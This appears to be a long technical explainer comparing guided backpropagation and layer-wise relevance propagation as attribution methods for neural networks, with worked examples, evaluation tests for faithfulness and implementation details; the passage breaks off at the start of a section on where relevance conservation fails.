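# Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation: why their attribution maps differ and which are faithful to the model

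## Attribution maps and what it means for one to be faithful

Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are two methods for explaining a single output of a trained neural network. Each sends a signal backward from the output to the input and gives every input feature a score. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and the scores, laid out in the shape of the image, form an attribution map. The map is meant to show which parts of a photograph contributed to the answer "cat". Both methods date from the mid-2010s and need little more than one forward and one backward pass through the network. They can produce very different maps for the same network and photograph. Explaining why requires some notation and a decision about what an attribution map should measure.

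### Rectifier networks

The networks in question consist of layers. Write hᵢ for the activations (the numbers) that come into a layer, and Wⱼᵢ for the weight on the connection from unit i to unit j. Unit j first forms a weighted sum,

zⱼ = Σᵢ Wⱼᵢ hᵢ + bⱼ

where the bias bⱼ is a constant that the network learns in training. The sum then goes through a rectifier, or ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so that hⱼ = max(0, zⱼ). The results are the input to the next layer. At the very bottom the activations are simply the input features x₁, x₂ and so on. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, fit the same description, except that they apply one small set of weights at every position of the image.

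The forward pass is the network's computation from input to output. The last layer has no rectifier and produces one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be negative. A final step turns the logits into probabilities. The letter f denotes the logit of the class being explained.

Here is a network small enough to work by hand, with two inputs, three hidden units and no biases:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
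- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₃ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- f = 4h₁ − h₂ + 2h₃

When x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the three sums are 1, 3 and −1, so the first two hidden units are on and the third is off. The output is f = 4 − 3 = 1.

### The gradient map and gradient × input

The backward pass starts at f and works down. Let rⱼ be the backward signal at unit j. In ordinary backpropagation, the procedure that also trains networks, this signal is the gradient ∂f/∂hⱼ, the rate at which f changes as hⱼ changes. The chain rule carries it from one layer to the layer below:

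rᵢ = Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ · [zⱼ > 0] · rⱼ

The bracket equals 1 if unit j was on in the forward pass and 0 if it was off. A rectifier that is off stays at zero under any small enough change, so no influence on the output can pass through it. This blocking rule is the forward mask. (The last layer, having no rectifier, has no bracket either, and the signal at f itself is 1.)

In the small network, the signals at the hidden units are the output weights 4, −1 and 2. The forward mask sets the third to zero. The signal at x₁ is then 4·1 + (−1)·1 = 3, and the signal at x₂ is 4·(−1) + (−1)·1 = −5. These two numbers are the gradient map, which many papers call a saliency map. Many papers display only the absolute values, which hides that raising x₂ would lower the output.

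Multiplying each gradient by its own input gives a second map, gradient × input. The scores are 3·2 = 6 for x₁ and −5·1 = −5 for x₂. They add up to 1, the value of f, and in any rectifier network without biases the scores add up to the output in this way. The gradients alone add up to −2, which has no particular meaning.

### Sensitivity and contribution

The multiplication looks like a small technical step, and its inventors proposed it merely to get sharper maps. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that it changes what the map measures. Their example is a linear model that forecasts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

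C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂

The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so the next dollar should go into the second, regardless of how much is already in each. Now suppose the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The forecast is $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first investment and $10,000 from the second. (The paper misprints the last figure as $1,000, which is inconsistent with its own total.) The first investment accounts for nearly all the forecast, even though the second has a far greater effect per dollar.

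Sensitivity is how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly, while contribution is how much of the present output the feature accounts for. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) explains that in a linear image classifier, a pixel's sensitivity depends only on its weight, while its contribution also depends on whether the feature is present.

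Unlike sensitivity, contribution has to be measured against a baseline. In the investment example, the baseline is an empty account. For gradient × input, it is an input of all zeros, which in many image formats is a black picture. In those formats, a black pixel scores zero no matter how much the network relies on that spot being dark. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that if the inputs have been rescaled around their average, zero represents the average state instead, and the same formula explains departures from it.

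Higgs and colleagues measured how far apart the two quantities are in a real network. They trained a small rectifier network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic three-variable model of convection, and computed explanations at 500 states of the system. They then correlated the signed scores of the gradient map with those of gradient × input and several versions of LRP. The correlations were between −0.08 and 0.02, partly because two of the three variables are negative about as often as positive, and a negative input flips the sign of its product with the gradient. Ignoring signs raised the correlations to 0.35 at most, so a map of one kind is still a poor substitute for a map of the other.

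Guided backpropagation starts from sensitivity. It is the gradient map with one further deletion at each rectifier. LRP starts from contribution.

### Where the two methods come from

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), a paper mainly about whether image classifiers need pooling layers. These layers shrink an image by keeping, say, only the largest value in each small patch. The team found that networks built from convolutions alone did about as well. To see what the higher units of such a network had learned, they tried DeconvNet, an earlier visualisation method that relies on a record of where each pooling layer found its maximum. A network without pooling has no such record, and for its higher layers DeconvNet produced no recognisable image structure. Guided backpropagation, which combines DeconvNet's deletion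 of negative signals with the forward mask of the true gradient, produced sharp pictures.

Springenberg and colleagues said plainly in that paper that guided backpropagation computes an "imputed" version of the gradient, not the true one. Their evidence for the method was how its images looked. Such evidence is reasonable if the aim is to get an impression of what a unit responds to, but it leaves open whether the scores account for any particular decision.

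LRP was designed to explain individual decisions. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), Bach, Binder and colleagues set out to split a classifier's output into one term per pixel, positive for evidence for the class and negative for evidence against it, so that a human expert could check the grounds of the decision. They rejected gradients for this purpose because a function's slope at a point has no direct relation to its value there. For example, a classifier can be very confident where every gradient is close to zero.

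Bach and colleagues defined LRP by the constraint that the relevance shares in every layer must add up to the model's output. Many rules satisfy this constraint, and some of them are useless. In one of their examples, a rule divides a linear classifier's score among the features in proportion to the absolute size of each feature's term. The shares add up to the score, but every feature counts as evidence for whatever the classifier answered. LRP is therefore a family of rules, and a result about one rule may not hold for another.

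Both methods are still in use. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi, 2026) applies eight methods from the Captum software library, including these two, to a network that assesses the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm from electrocardiograms. Guided backpropagation is also part of Guided Grad-CAM, where it supplies the fine detail and a coarser method locates the object (*Visualizing Uncertainty*, 2026).

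LRP has spread further from images. Higgs and colleagues review its use in weather and climate research. *CRANE* (2026) uses it to find neurons in multilingual language models that matter for a particular language, and *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses it to trace why a language model preferred a wrong answer to a right one. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses the scores to reduce errors while the model is running. These three language-model papers rely on rules that other researchers adapted in 2024 to transformers, the architecture behind language models. For models of single-cell biology, *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) uses a different combination of LRP rules for each architecture, chosen by how well it scores on a test of faithfulness.

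### What faithfulness means

That last procedure assumes that someone can tell a faithful map from an unfaithful one. A map is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model's output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing this with plausibility, which is how right an explanation looks to a person. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. An explanation that convinces the judge but misdescribes the model may be worse than no explanation.

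Jacovi and Goldberg also invent a system to show how easily plausibility can be mistaken for faithfulness. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use it will make better decisions, because explanations that look silly alert them to errors. Yet the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its answer. From this and similar cases, they conclude that human judgement of an explanation should play no part in testing its faithfulness. In an image, for example, a crisp outline of a dog looks like a good explanation of the answer "dog" whether or not the network used the outline.

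Without human judgement, there is little to check a map against, because the correct map is usually unknown, even to the people who built the network. If the map for "cow" highlights the grass, the network may rely on grass or the method may be at fault, and the map alone doesn't show which. Ancona and colleagues give this ambiguity as the reason attribution methods are hard to evaluate.

The definition is also loose enough to allow conflicting measurements. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three accepted measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures are comprehensiveness, the fall in the output after deleting the features an explanation picks out, and sufficiency, the fall after deleting everything else. For a faithful explanation, the first should be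 large and the second small.

They can conflict even in a simple case. Suppose a model's score is 0.6 if feature a or feature b is present, plus 0.4 if feature c is present. All three are present, so the score is 1. One explanation highlights a and another highlights c.

| Explanation | Fall after deleting the feature (should be large) | Fall after deleting everything else (should be small) |
|---|---|---|
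| a | 0 | 0.4 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Comprehensiveness ranks c above a because b makes up for a when a is removed, while sufficiency ranks a above c because a alone preserves more of the score. Neither measure is wrong, but they use different criteria for a good explanation. Anyone who reports that a map "is faithful" has chosen between such criteria, knowingly or not.

Another problem with deleting features is that a photograph with grey squares pasted over it may be unlike anything the network saw in training. The output may then fall because the picture is strange, not because the squares covered something important. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that the scores predict the effect of changing the input and that the changes be of a kind the model saw in training, though few image classifiers meet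 the second condition.

Researchers have responded with several kinds of test, most of which appear in the survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*:

- An occlusion test removes or blurs the highest-scored regions and measures how far the output falls.
- A retraining test removes the highest-scored pixels from the training images, trains a new network on what is left, and measures the loss of accuracy, so that the altered images are no longer strange to the network.
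- A weight randomisation test replaces the trained weights with random ones, usually from the top layer down, and measures how far the map changes.
- A check of class sensitivity explains a different class for the same image and looks for a change in the map.
- A localisation test measures how much of the map falls inside a box that people have drawn around the object.
- A test with known answers uses a task or a model built so that the right scores follow from its construction.

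These tests differ in what they can establish. Localisation scores a map by how well it agrees with people, so it partly measures plausibility, and it would give a low score to a faithful map of a network that relies on the grass. Weight randomisation can only expose failures. Sarpong and Commey call passing it necessary but not sufficient, since a map may change with the weights and still misrepresent what they do. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail somewhere, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information. They ask researchers to report how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, instead of simply labelling it faithful or unfaithful.

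## How guided backpropagation changes the backward pass

Guided backpropagation differs from ordinary backpropagation only in how it handles rectifiers. It passes the signal back through convolutions and other weighted sums exactly as ordinary backpropagation does.

### One rectifier under three rules

Let z be the sum that a rectifier unit computes in the forward pass, and r the signal it receives from the layer above in the backward pass. The true gradient passes r on only if z is positive (the forward mask). DeconvNet passes r on only if r is positive, whether or not the unit was on (the backward mask). Guided backpropagation applies both masks, so it passes r on only if z and r are both positive. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) define the three methods in the same way in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*.

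Four units are enough to show every case:

| Unit | Sum z | Signal r from above | True gradient passes | DeconvNet passes | Guided backpropagation passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a single unit in the layer below feeds all four, with weights 1, 2, 1 and 1. Its signal is then 5·1 − 4·2 = −3 under the true gradient, 5 + 3 = 8 under DeconvNet, and 5 under guided backpropagation. The true gradient is negative, so raising this unit's activation slightly would lower the output. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation still give the unit a positive score because both delete the −4, which outweighs the 5 once it is multiplied by its weight of 2.

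For a whole layer, the guided rule is

r(l−1) = Wᵀ M [r(l)]⁺

Here r(l) is the vector of signals arriving at the rectifiers of layer l in the backward pass, and [ ]⁺ replaces every negative entry with zero. M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that was on in the forward pass and a 0 for the rest. Wᵀ, the transposed weight matrix, carries the result down to the layer below. Without [ ]⁺ the formula gives the true gradient, and without M it gives DeconvNet's backward rule.

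Guided backpropagation deletes negative signals at every layer of rectifiers, so the result is not the same as computing the gradient map and then erasing its negative values. The guided map can still contain negative scores. In the small network from the previous section, the signals at the three hidden units are 4, −1 and 2, and the third unit is off. Guided backpropagation keeps only the 4, which the first-layer weights turn into scores of 4 for x₁ and −4 for x₂. The gradient map was 3 and −5, and DeconvNet gives 2 and −2. The −4 remains in the guided map because there is no rectifier between the first layer of weights and the input.

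### Where the backward mask came from

The backward mask predates guided backpropagation. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to show which pattern in an image had caused a given unit to activate, not to modify a gradient. Their method, DeconvNet, runs the network in reverse. At each pooling layer, it puts the signal back at the position where the forward pass found the maximum. It then sets negative values to zero and applies the layer's filters in flipped form. Zeiler and Fergus removed the negative values because activations in a rectifier network are never negative, so their reconstruction shouldn't be either.

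Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, showed a month later that this procedure is nearly the same as backpropagation. Backpropagation also convolves with the flipped filter in a convolutional layer and sends the gradient to the recorded maxima in a pooling layer. The only difference is at the rectifier, where DeconvNet masks by the sign of the backward signal instead of the sign of the forward input. In a later survey, *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021) give the backward mask a new justification, describing it as a way to let through only positive influences on the output.

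Springenberg and colleagues' network had no pooling layers, so DeconvNet had no recorded maxima to use. It still worked for the lowest layers, where units respond to simple patterns that vary little and can be drawn without reference to a particular image. Units in higher layers respond to many different-looking inputs, so no single picture represents them, and the backward pass needs information from a specific image. In DeconvNet, only the recorded maxima provide that information. Springenberg and colleagues replaced them with the forward mask, which also depends on the image and is available in any rectifier network. They kept the backward mask to block signals from neurons that lower the activation of the unit being visualized.

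Their comparison used a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. After training, they replaced its strided convolutions (which shrink the image by skipping positions) with max-pooling layers, to provide the maxima that DeconvNet uses. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without pooling, while DeconvNet failed completely without it. Adding pooling after training might have put DeconvNet at a disadvantage, so they also tried a network that had pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation again gave the cleaner pictures.

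The pictures mostly show the single most active unit for an image. The paper does not measure whether the highlighted pixels mattered to the unit, or compare the maps for two classes on one photograph. Zeiler and Fergus had gone a little further with DeconvNet by sliding a grey square across three test images. The activity of a feature map (the outputs of one filter at all positions) dropped strongly when the square covered the region that DeconvNet had drawn. In one of those images, the strongest feature map responded to the text on a car but the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel, so an accurate picture of one unit can leave out what the decision depends on.

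Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), separated the effects of the forward mask, the backward mask and the recorded maxima by building a backward pass for each of the eight combinations. Only the passes with a backward mask recovered the edges of objects. Using both masks without the maxima gave an arguably crisper image than DeconvNet, which uses the maxima. The two concluded that sharpness depends mainly on the backward mask, which is absent from the true gradient, then on the forward mask, and least on the maxima.

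### A map that is not a gradient

A gradient can be checked by changing the input slightly. In the small network, the gradient at x₁ is 3, so raising x₁ from 2 to 2.1 should raise the output by 0.3, and it does, from 1 to 1.3. If the guided score of 4 were the gradient, the output would rise by 0.4 instead. Mahendran and Vedaldi note that of their eight backward passes, only the unmodified one has an immediate interpretation, as the derivative of the network.

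In this example, the guided scores are the exact gradient of a different network, f = 4h₁ + 2h₃, which omits the second hidden unit because its output weight is negative. The same reduced network works for every image because there is only one layer of rectifiers, so the signals at the hidden units are always the output weights. In a deeper network, the signs of the signals depend on which units are on in the layers above. The set of deleted connections therefore varies from image to image, and no single reduced network can replace the original.

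The guided pass also loses linearity. Once an image has fixed the forward masks, ordinary backpropagation only multiplies the starting signal by a series of matrices. Starting with −1 at the output instead of 1 therefore reverses the sign of every score, and the map for the difference between two logits is the difference between their maps. Guided backpropagation still doubles every score when the starting signal doubles, but reversing the signal's sign doesn't simply reverse the scores. Starting from −1 in the small network, the signals at the hidden units are −4, 1 and −2. Only the second is positive, and its unit is on, so the guided map is 1 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. This map for "not this class" has no simple relation to the map for "this class", which was 4 and −4. Someone asking why a network preferred "cat" to "dog" therefore can't assume that subtracting one guided map from the other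 gives the guided map of the difference between the logits.

In a purely linear model, which has no rectifiers and therefore no masks, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation both reduce to the gradient, as Nie and colleagues point out. The same can happen in part of a network. In *Towards Transparent AI Systems* (2016), Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to a model that answers questions about pictures. The part that processed the words had no rectifiers, so the scores for words were true gradients while the scores for pixels were not. Goyal and colleagues read both as showing where a small change would affect the model's confidence most, which is correct only for the words.

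They also compared their pixel maps with records of which regions people had needed to see to answer the same questions. The rank correlation was 0.292 for guided backpropagation and 0.173 for maps made by covering parts of the picture and measuring the change in the model's answer. Two people's records correlated at 0.623. The guided maps matched human attention better than the covering maps did, even though the covering maps measure the model's behaviour directly. This makes the guided maps more plausible, but it gives no reason to prefer them as accounts of the model.

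### Implementation, and networks without ordinary rectifiers

Neural network software lets the user replace the backward step of any operation. An implementation of guided backpropagation gives each rectifier a new backward function and leaves the forward pass unchanged. In SignXAI, an explanation library, this function multiplies the incoming signal by two masks, an input mask that keeps it where the rectifier's input was positive and a second mask that keeps it where the signal itself is positive. Captum lets the ordinary backward step apply the input mask, then sets negative results to zero. For DeconvNet, Captum sets negative values in the incoming signal to zero without applying the input mask.

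Captum finds rectifiers by searching the model for nn.ReLU components. Many programmers apply the rectifier as a function call instead, which the search doesn't find. The library's documentation warns about this, but the program still runs and uses the ordinary derivative at those points. If a model uses function calls for all its rectifiers, the map labelled "guided backpropagation" is the same as the gradient map.

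In the PyTorch forum thread *Guided backprop*, a user asked whether all such calls could safely be replaced with one nn.ReLU module shared by every layer. The answer depends on whether the backward function needs stored values from the forward pass. Captum's function needs only the signal it receives at each backward step, so sharing is harmless in principle. Other implementations, such as the one in the TRW library, store the ReLU's output during the forward pass. If they keep only one output per module, each layer overwrites the previous layer's output, and the lower layers then get the wrong forward mask. Storing a separate output for each use avoids this problem.

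Many newer networks have no rectifiers. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) names the language models BERT and RoBERTa among the many that use GELU, a smooth substitute. GELU multiplies its input z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Small negative inputs therefore produce small negative outputs, which removes Zeiler and Fergus's original reason for the backward mask. *Hierarchical Feature-level Reverse Propagation for Post-Training Neural Networks* (2025) puts GELU's minimum at z ≈ −0.75, where the output is about −0.17. Below that point the slope is negative, so the true backward pass reverses the sign of the signal.

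With a rectifier, it makes no difference whether the program deletes negative signals before or after it multiplies by the slope, since the slope is always 0 or 1. With GELU the order matters. At z = −1 the slope is about −0.083:

| Signal from above | True gradient passes | Delete negatives first, then multiply | Multiply first, then delete negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| −6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

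The two versions keep opposite signals, and the 2014 definition doesn't determine which is right because it covers only rectifiers. Captum applies neither version to GELU, so it returns the plain gradient for a network that uses only GELU.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) proposes a different backward rule for smooth activations. It treats GELU as the input z times a gate, Φ(z), and multiplies the backward signal by the gate (with an adjustable softness) instead of by GELU's slope. The gate is always positive, so it works like a soft forward mask and never reverses the signal's sign. The paper's rule has no backward mask, but adding one before or after the gate would give the same result.

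### RectGrad and Guided Grad-CAM

Two later methods build on the guided rule. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, propose RectGrad, which passes a signal through a rectifier only if the unit's activation times the signal exceeds a threshold. The product is a rough measure of how much the unit contributes to the output. With the threshold at zero, the rule is exactly that of guided backpropagation, because an activation is never negative and the product can be positive only if the unit is on and the signal is positive. (RectGrad also multiplies the final map by the input and drops negative scores.)

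Kim and colleagues set the threshold separately for each layer, typically so that only the top 2% of units pass. They justify the criterion with a linear example:

f = a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄

The activations are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the four products are 3, 20, −100 and 0. If only one unit may pass, RectGrad selects the second. Selecting by activation alone would pick the first unit, and selecting by signal alone would pick the fourth, which is off. The third has by far the largest effect on the output, but RectGrad excludes it because the effect is negative. Kim and colleagues defend this by arguing that a classifier picks the class with the largest score, so the units that matter are those that raise it. RectGrad therefore selects positive evidence more strictly than guided backpropagation does.

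The retraining test on small photographs removed growing shares of the highest-scored pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. RectGrad scored 0.5385, guided backpropagation 0.5504 and a random choice of pixels 0.5562, so both methods were only slightly better than chance. Removing the lowest-scored pixels instead produced a wider gap. RectGrad scored 0.3382, guided backpropagation 0.4270 and the random choice 0.4438, and lower was again better. RectGrad was clearly better at identifying pixels that the networks could do without, while guided backpropagation was still close to chance.

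Guided Grad-CAM addresses a different weakness, that guided maps for different classes look nearly the same. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) first compute a coarse map for the chosen class from the last convolutional layer. They average the true gradient of the class score over all positions of each feature map, sum the feature maps using these averages as weights, and set negative values to zero. They then enlarge the resulting grid, about 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used, to the size of the image and multiply it pixel by pixel by the guided map.

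Selvaraju and colleagues tested the combination by showing 43 online workers maps for photographs that contained two kinds of object and asking which kind each map depicted. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. Random guessing would give about 50%. DeconvNet did better than guided backpropagation, at 53.33%, even though the researchers found its pictures less attractive.

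Selvaraju and colleagues also compared the maps with occlusion results on 2,510 images. The rank correlation was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.254 for the coarse map and 0.261 for the product of the two. Nearly all the combined map's agreement with the model's measured behaviour therefore came from the coarse map, and the guided detail added 0.007. That detail is what viewers are most likely to find convincing. In one of the paper's examples, the combined map for "tiger cat" highlights the animal's stripes, which the researchers consider important for predicting that breed. The coarse map does select the cat rather than the dog beside it, but the stripes come from the guided map, which looks much the same when the class is "boxer". Their appearance is therefore weak evidence that the network used them to recognise a tiger cat.

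## How layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output

LRP treats the explained logit f as a fixed amount to divide among the input features. It gives the output unit a relevance of f and works down the network one layer at a time. Conservation requires the relevance in every layer to add up to that same amount. If Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in one layer and Rᵢ that of unit i in the layer below, then

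f = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ = …

and so on down to the pixels.

At each step, LRP gives input i of unit j a share sⱼᵢ of that unit's relevance. An input that feeds several units adds up what it receives from all of them:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ sⱼᵢ Rⱼ

If the shares at every unit add up to 1, the total relevance stays the same from one layer to the next, because Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σⱼ (Σᵢ sⱼᵢ) Rⱼ = Σⱼ Rⱼ. Individual shares can still be negative or larger than 1.

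Conservation makes relevance scores easy to add together. For instance, some models in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* split a gene's name into several tokens, and the paper sums the tokens' relevance to get the gene's. But a rule can conserve relevance and still be useless. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) mentions one rule that spreads f evenly over all the pixels and another that assigns all of it to the first pixel.

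### LRP-0 and its equality with gradient × input

The basic rule, LRP-0, divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to the unit's sum:

sⱼᵢ = Wⱼᵢhᵢ / zⱼ

In the small network from the first section, with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the output of 1 is the sum of 4 from h₁ and −3 from h₂, so these are the relevances of the two units. The sum at h₁ consists of 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, so h₁ passes 8 to x₁ and −4 to x₂. The sum at h₂ consists of 2 from x₁ and 1 from x₂, so h₂ passes −2 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. The totals are 6 for x₁ and −5 for x₂. The third hidden unit was off, so it contributed nothing to the output and receives no relevance. LRP-0 therefore needs no separate forward mask.

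The scores 6 and −5 are also those of gradient × input, and this is no coincidence. In any rectifier network without biases, the LRP-0 relevance of every unit equals its activation times its gradient, Rⱼ = hⱼrⱼ. At the output, the relevance is f and the gradient is 1, so the claim holds there. Now suppose it holds in some layer, and put hⱼrⱼ in place of Rⱼ in the LRP-0 formula for the layer below:

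Rᵢ = Σⱼ (Wⱼᵢhᵢ / zⱼ) hⱼrⱼ = hᵢ Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ (hⱼ / zⱼ) rⱼ

For a rectifier, hⱼ / zⱼ is 1 if the unit was on and 0 if it was off, so it equals the forward mask. The remaining sum is the chain rule for rᵢ, so Rᵢ = hᵢrᵢ and the claim holds one layer further down. Repeating this step down to the input gives Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, credit Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) with first noting the equality between LRP-0 and gradient × input. LRP-0 is therefore a gradient method, with the same strengths and faults as gradient × input.

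The proof requires the ratio hⱼ / zⱼ to be 0 or 1, which is true only of rectifiers. LRP usually passes relevance through any activation function unchanged. With GELU, the smooth substitute from the previous section, the ratio is the gate Φ(zⱼ), while the true gradient uses GELU's slope. LRP-0 therefore differs from gradient × input in such networks, and it avoids the sign reversals that make guided backpropagation ambiguous there.

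### The other rules

*Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Samek, Arras and colleagues) lists the rules commonly used for image networks, each of which changes the LRP-0 shares differently.

The ε rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as zⱼ:

sⱼᵢ = Wⱼᵢhᵢ / (zⱼ ± ε)

The ε rule prevents division by numbers close to zero. When large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, their sum is close to zero, so LRP-0 produces very large shares of opposite sign. The ε rule shrinks these shares.

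The γ rule gives extra weight to positive connections. Writing W⁺ for a weight with negative values set to zero, the shares are

sⱼᵢ = hᵢ(Wⱼᵢ + γWⱼᵢ⁺) / Σₖ hₖ(Wⱼₖ + γWⱼₖ⁺)

With γ = 0 this is LRP-0. As γ grows, negative contributions count for less and less.

The αβ rule separates the two signs completely. It divides α times the unit's relevance among the positive contributions and −β times the relevance among the negative ones, with α − β = 1:

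sⱼᵢ = α (Wⱼᵢhᵢ)⁺ / Σₖ (Wⱼₖhₖ)⁺ − β (Wⱼᵢhᵢ)⁻ / Σₖ (Wⱼₖhₖ)⁻

Here, ⁺ denotes the positive part of a value and ⁻ the negative part. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z+ rule, which ignores negative contributions. The γ rule approaches the z+ rule as γ goes to infinity.

These are the scores for the small network when one rule handles both layers:

| Rule | h₁ | h₂ | x₁ | x₂ | Input total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
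| LRP-0 | 4 | −3 | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| ε rule, ε = 0.1 | 3.64 | −2.73 | 4.85 | −4.19 | 0.67 |
| γ rule, γ = 1 | 1.6 | −0.6 | 1.73 | −0.73 | 1 |
| αβ rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 2.67 | −2.67 | 0 |
| z+ rule | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For the same network and input, these five methods, all called LRP, give x₂ scores ranging from −5 to 0.

Each of these maps equals the input times a modified gradient. The ε rule modifies the gradient mildly, replacing the ratio hⱼ / zⱼ with hⱼ / (zⱼ + ε), so weakly active units pass on less. The γ and z+ rules also change the weights, so the result is no longer the derivative of the network. Under the z+ rule, the backward pass uses W⁺ where the gradient uses W. The z+ rule therefore filters by sign, as guided backpropagation does, but it removes terms according to the sign of a contribution, while guided backpropagation uses the sign of the backward signal.

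The first layer needs its own rule because its inputs are pixels, not rectifier outputs. After the usual rescaling, pixels can be negative, and a positive weight on a negative pixel makes a negative contribution, so the γ rule would boost the wrong terms. The bounded-pixel rule (also called the zB rule) uses the lowest and highest values that a pixel can take, lᵢ and uᵢ. It makes the shares proportional to

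Wⱼᵢxᵢ − Wⱼᵢ⁺lᵢ − Wⱼᵢ⁻uᵢ = Wⱼᵢ⁺(xᵢ − lᵢ) + Wⱼᵢ⁻(xᵢ − uᵢ)

Both terms on the right are nonnegative, so every share is too. Suppose the inputs of the small network range from 0 to 4, and the z+ rule has given all the relevance to h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂). Then x₁ scores 2 − 0 = 2 and x₂ scores (−1)(1 − 4) = 3, so their shares are 0.4 and 0.6. The second input receives relevance because it is low, since a value of 4 would have made the unit output zero. For the same reason, a black pixel can receive relevance under this rule even if black is coded as zero.

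If the inputs have no known bounds, the w² rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. A flat rule divides it equally, whatever the weights, which is useful only for showing which region of the image feeds into a unit.

### Why the rule changes with depth

LRP-0 treats positive and negative contributions alike, but its maps are noisy in deep networks. Samek and colleagues attribute this to shattered gradients. As depth grows, the gradient varies so erratically from one input to the next that it resembles noise, and this makes LRP-0 maps noisy too. They recommend LRP-0 only for the simplest part of the network, such as the very top layers.

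They prefer the ε rule for the fully connected layers near the output and the highest convolutional layers, because it removes units whose contributions mostly cancel. In lower layers, where many nonlinear layers separate a pixel from the output, they consider it hard to tell whether a single pixel helped or hurt. There they use the γ or αβ rule, which gives relevance to groups of pixels by favouring positive contributions. For the first layer, they use the bounded-pixel or w² rule.

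This is a convention for image classifiers, and other rules can work better on other networks. Samek and colleagues report that the ε rule works well throughout a convolutional network for text. The z+ rule is too unselective on a typical image classifier but did best on a model that answers questions about pictures. They still suggest using the z+ rule in every hidden layer as a default for an unfamiliar rectifier network, because it has no parameter to set.

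A rule's parameters can matter as much as the choice of rule. Montavon and colleagues found that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well for the ImageNet classifier CaffeNet, but gave maps that were too sparse for another, GoogLeNet, and a large amount of negative relevance for networks that recognise digits. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) applies the γ rule to an image transformer with γ = 130 in the convolutional layer and γ = 0.001 in the linear layers. In the convolutional layer, a positive weight therefore counts 131 times as much as a negative weight of equal size, which is close to the z+ rule. The linear layers nearly follow LRP-0. Knowing that a paper used the γ rule is therefore of little use without the value of γ for each layer.

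Sixt and Landgraf object that nobody has a principled way to choose the rules. They quote Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), who advise in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* asking the human what kind of explanation is most understandable. That advice selects for plausibility, not faithfulness. Samek and colleagues suggest choosing the rules by an objective measure of explanation quality where one exists, but the map then depends on which measure is chosen.

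### Where the total leaks

Conservation holds exactly only if the shares at every unit add up to 1. Several common features of networks and rules prevent this.

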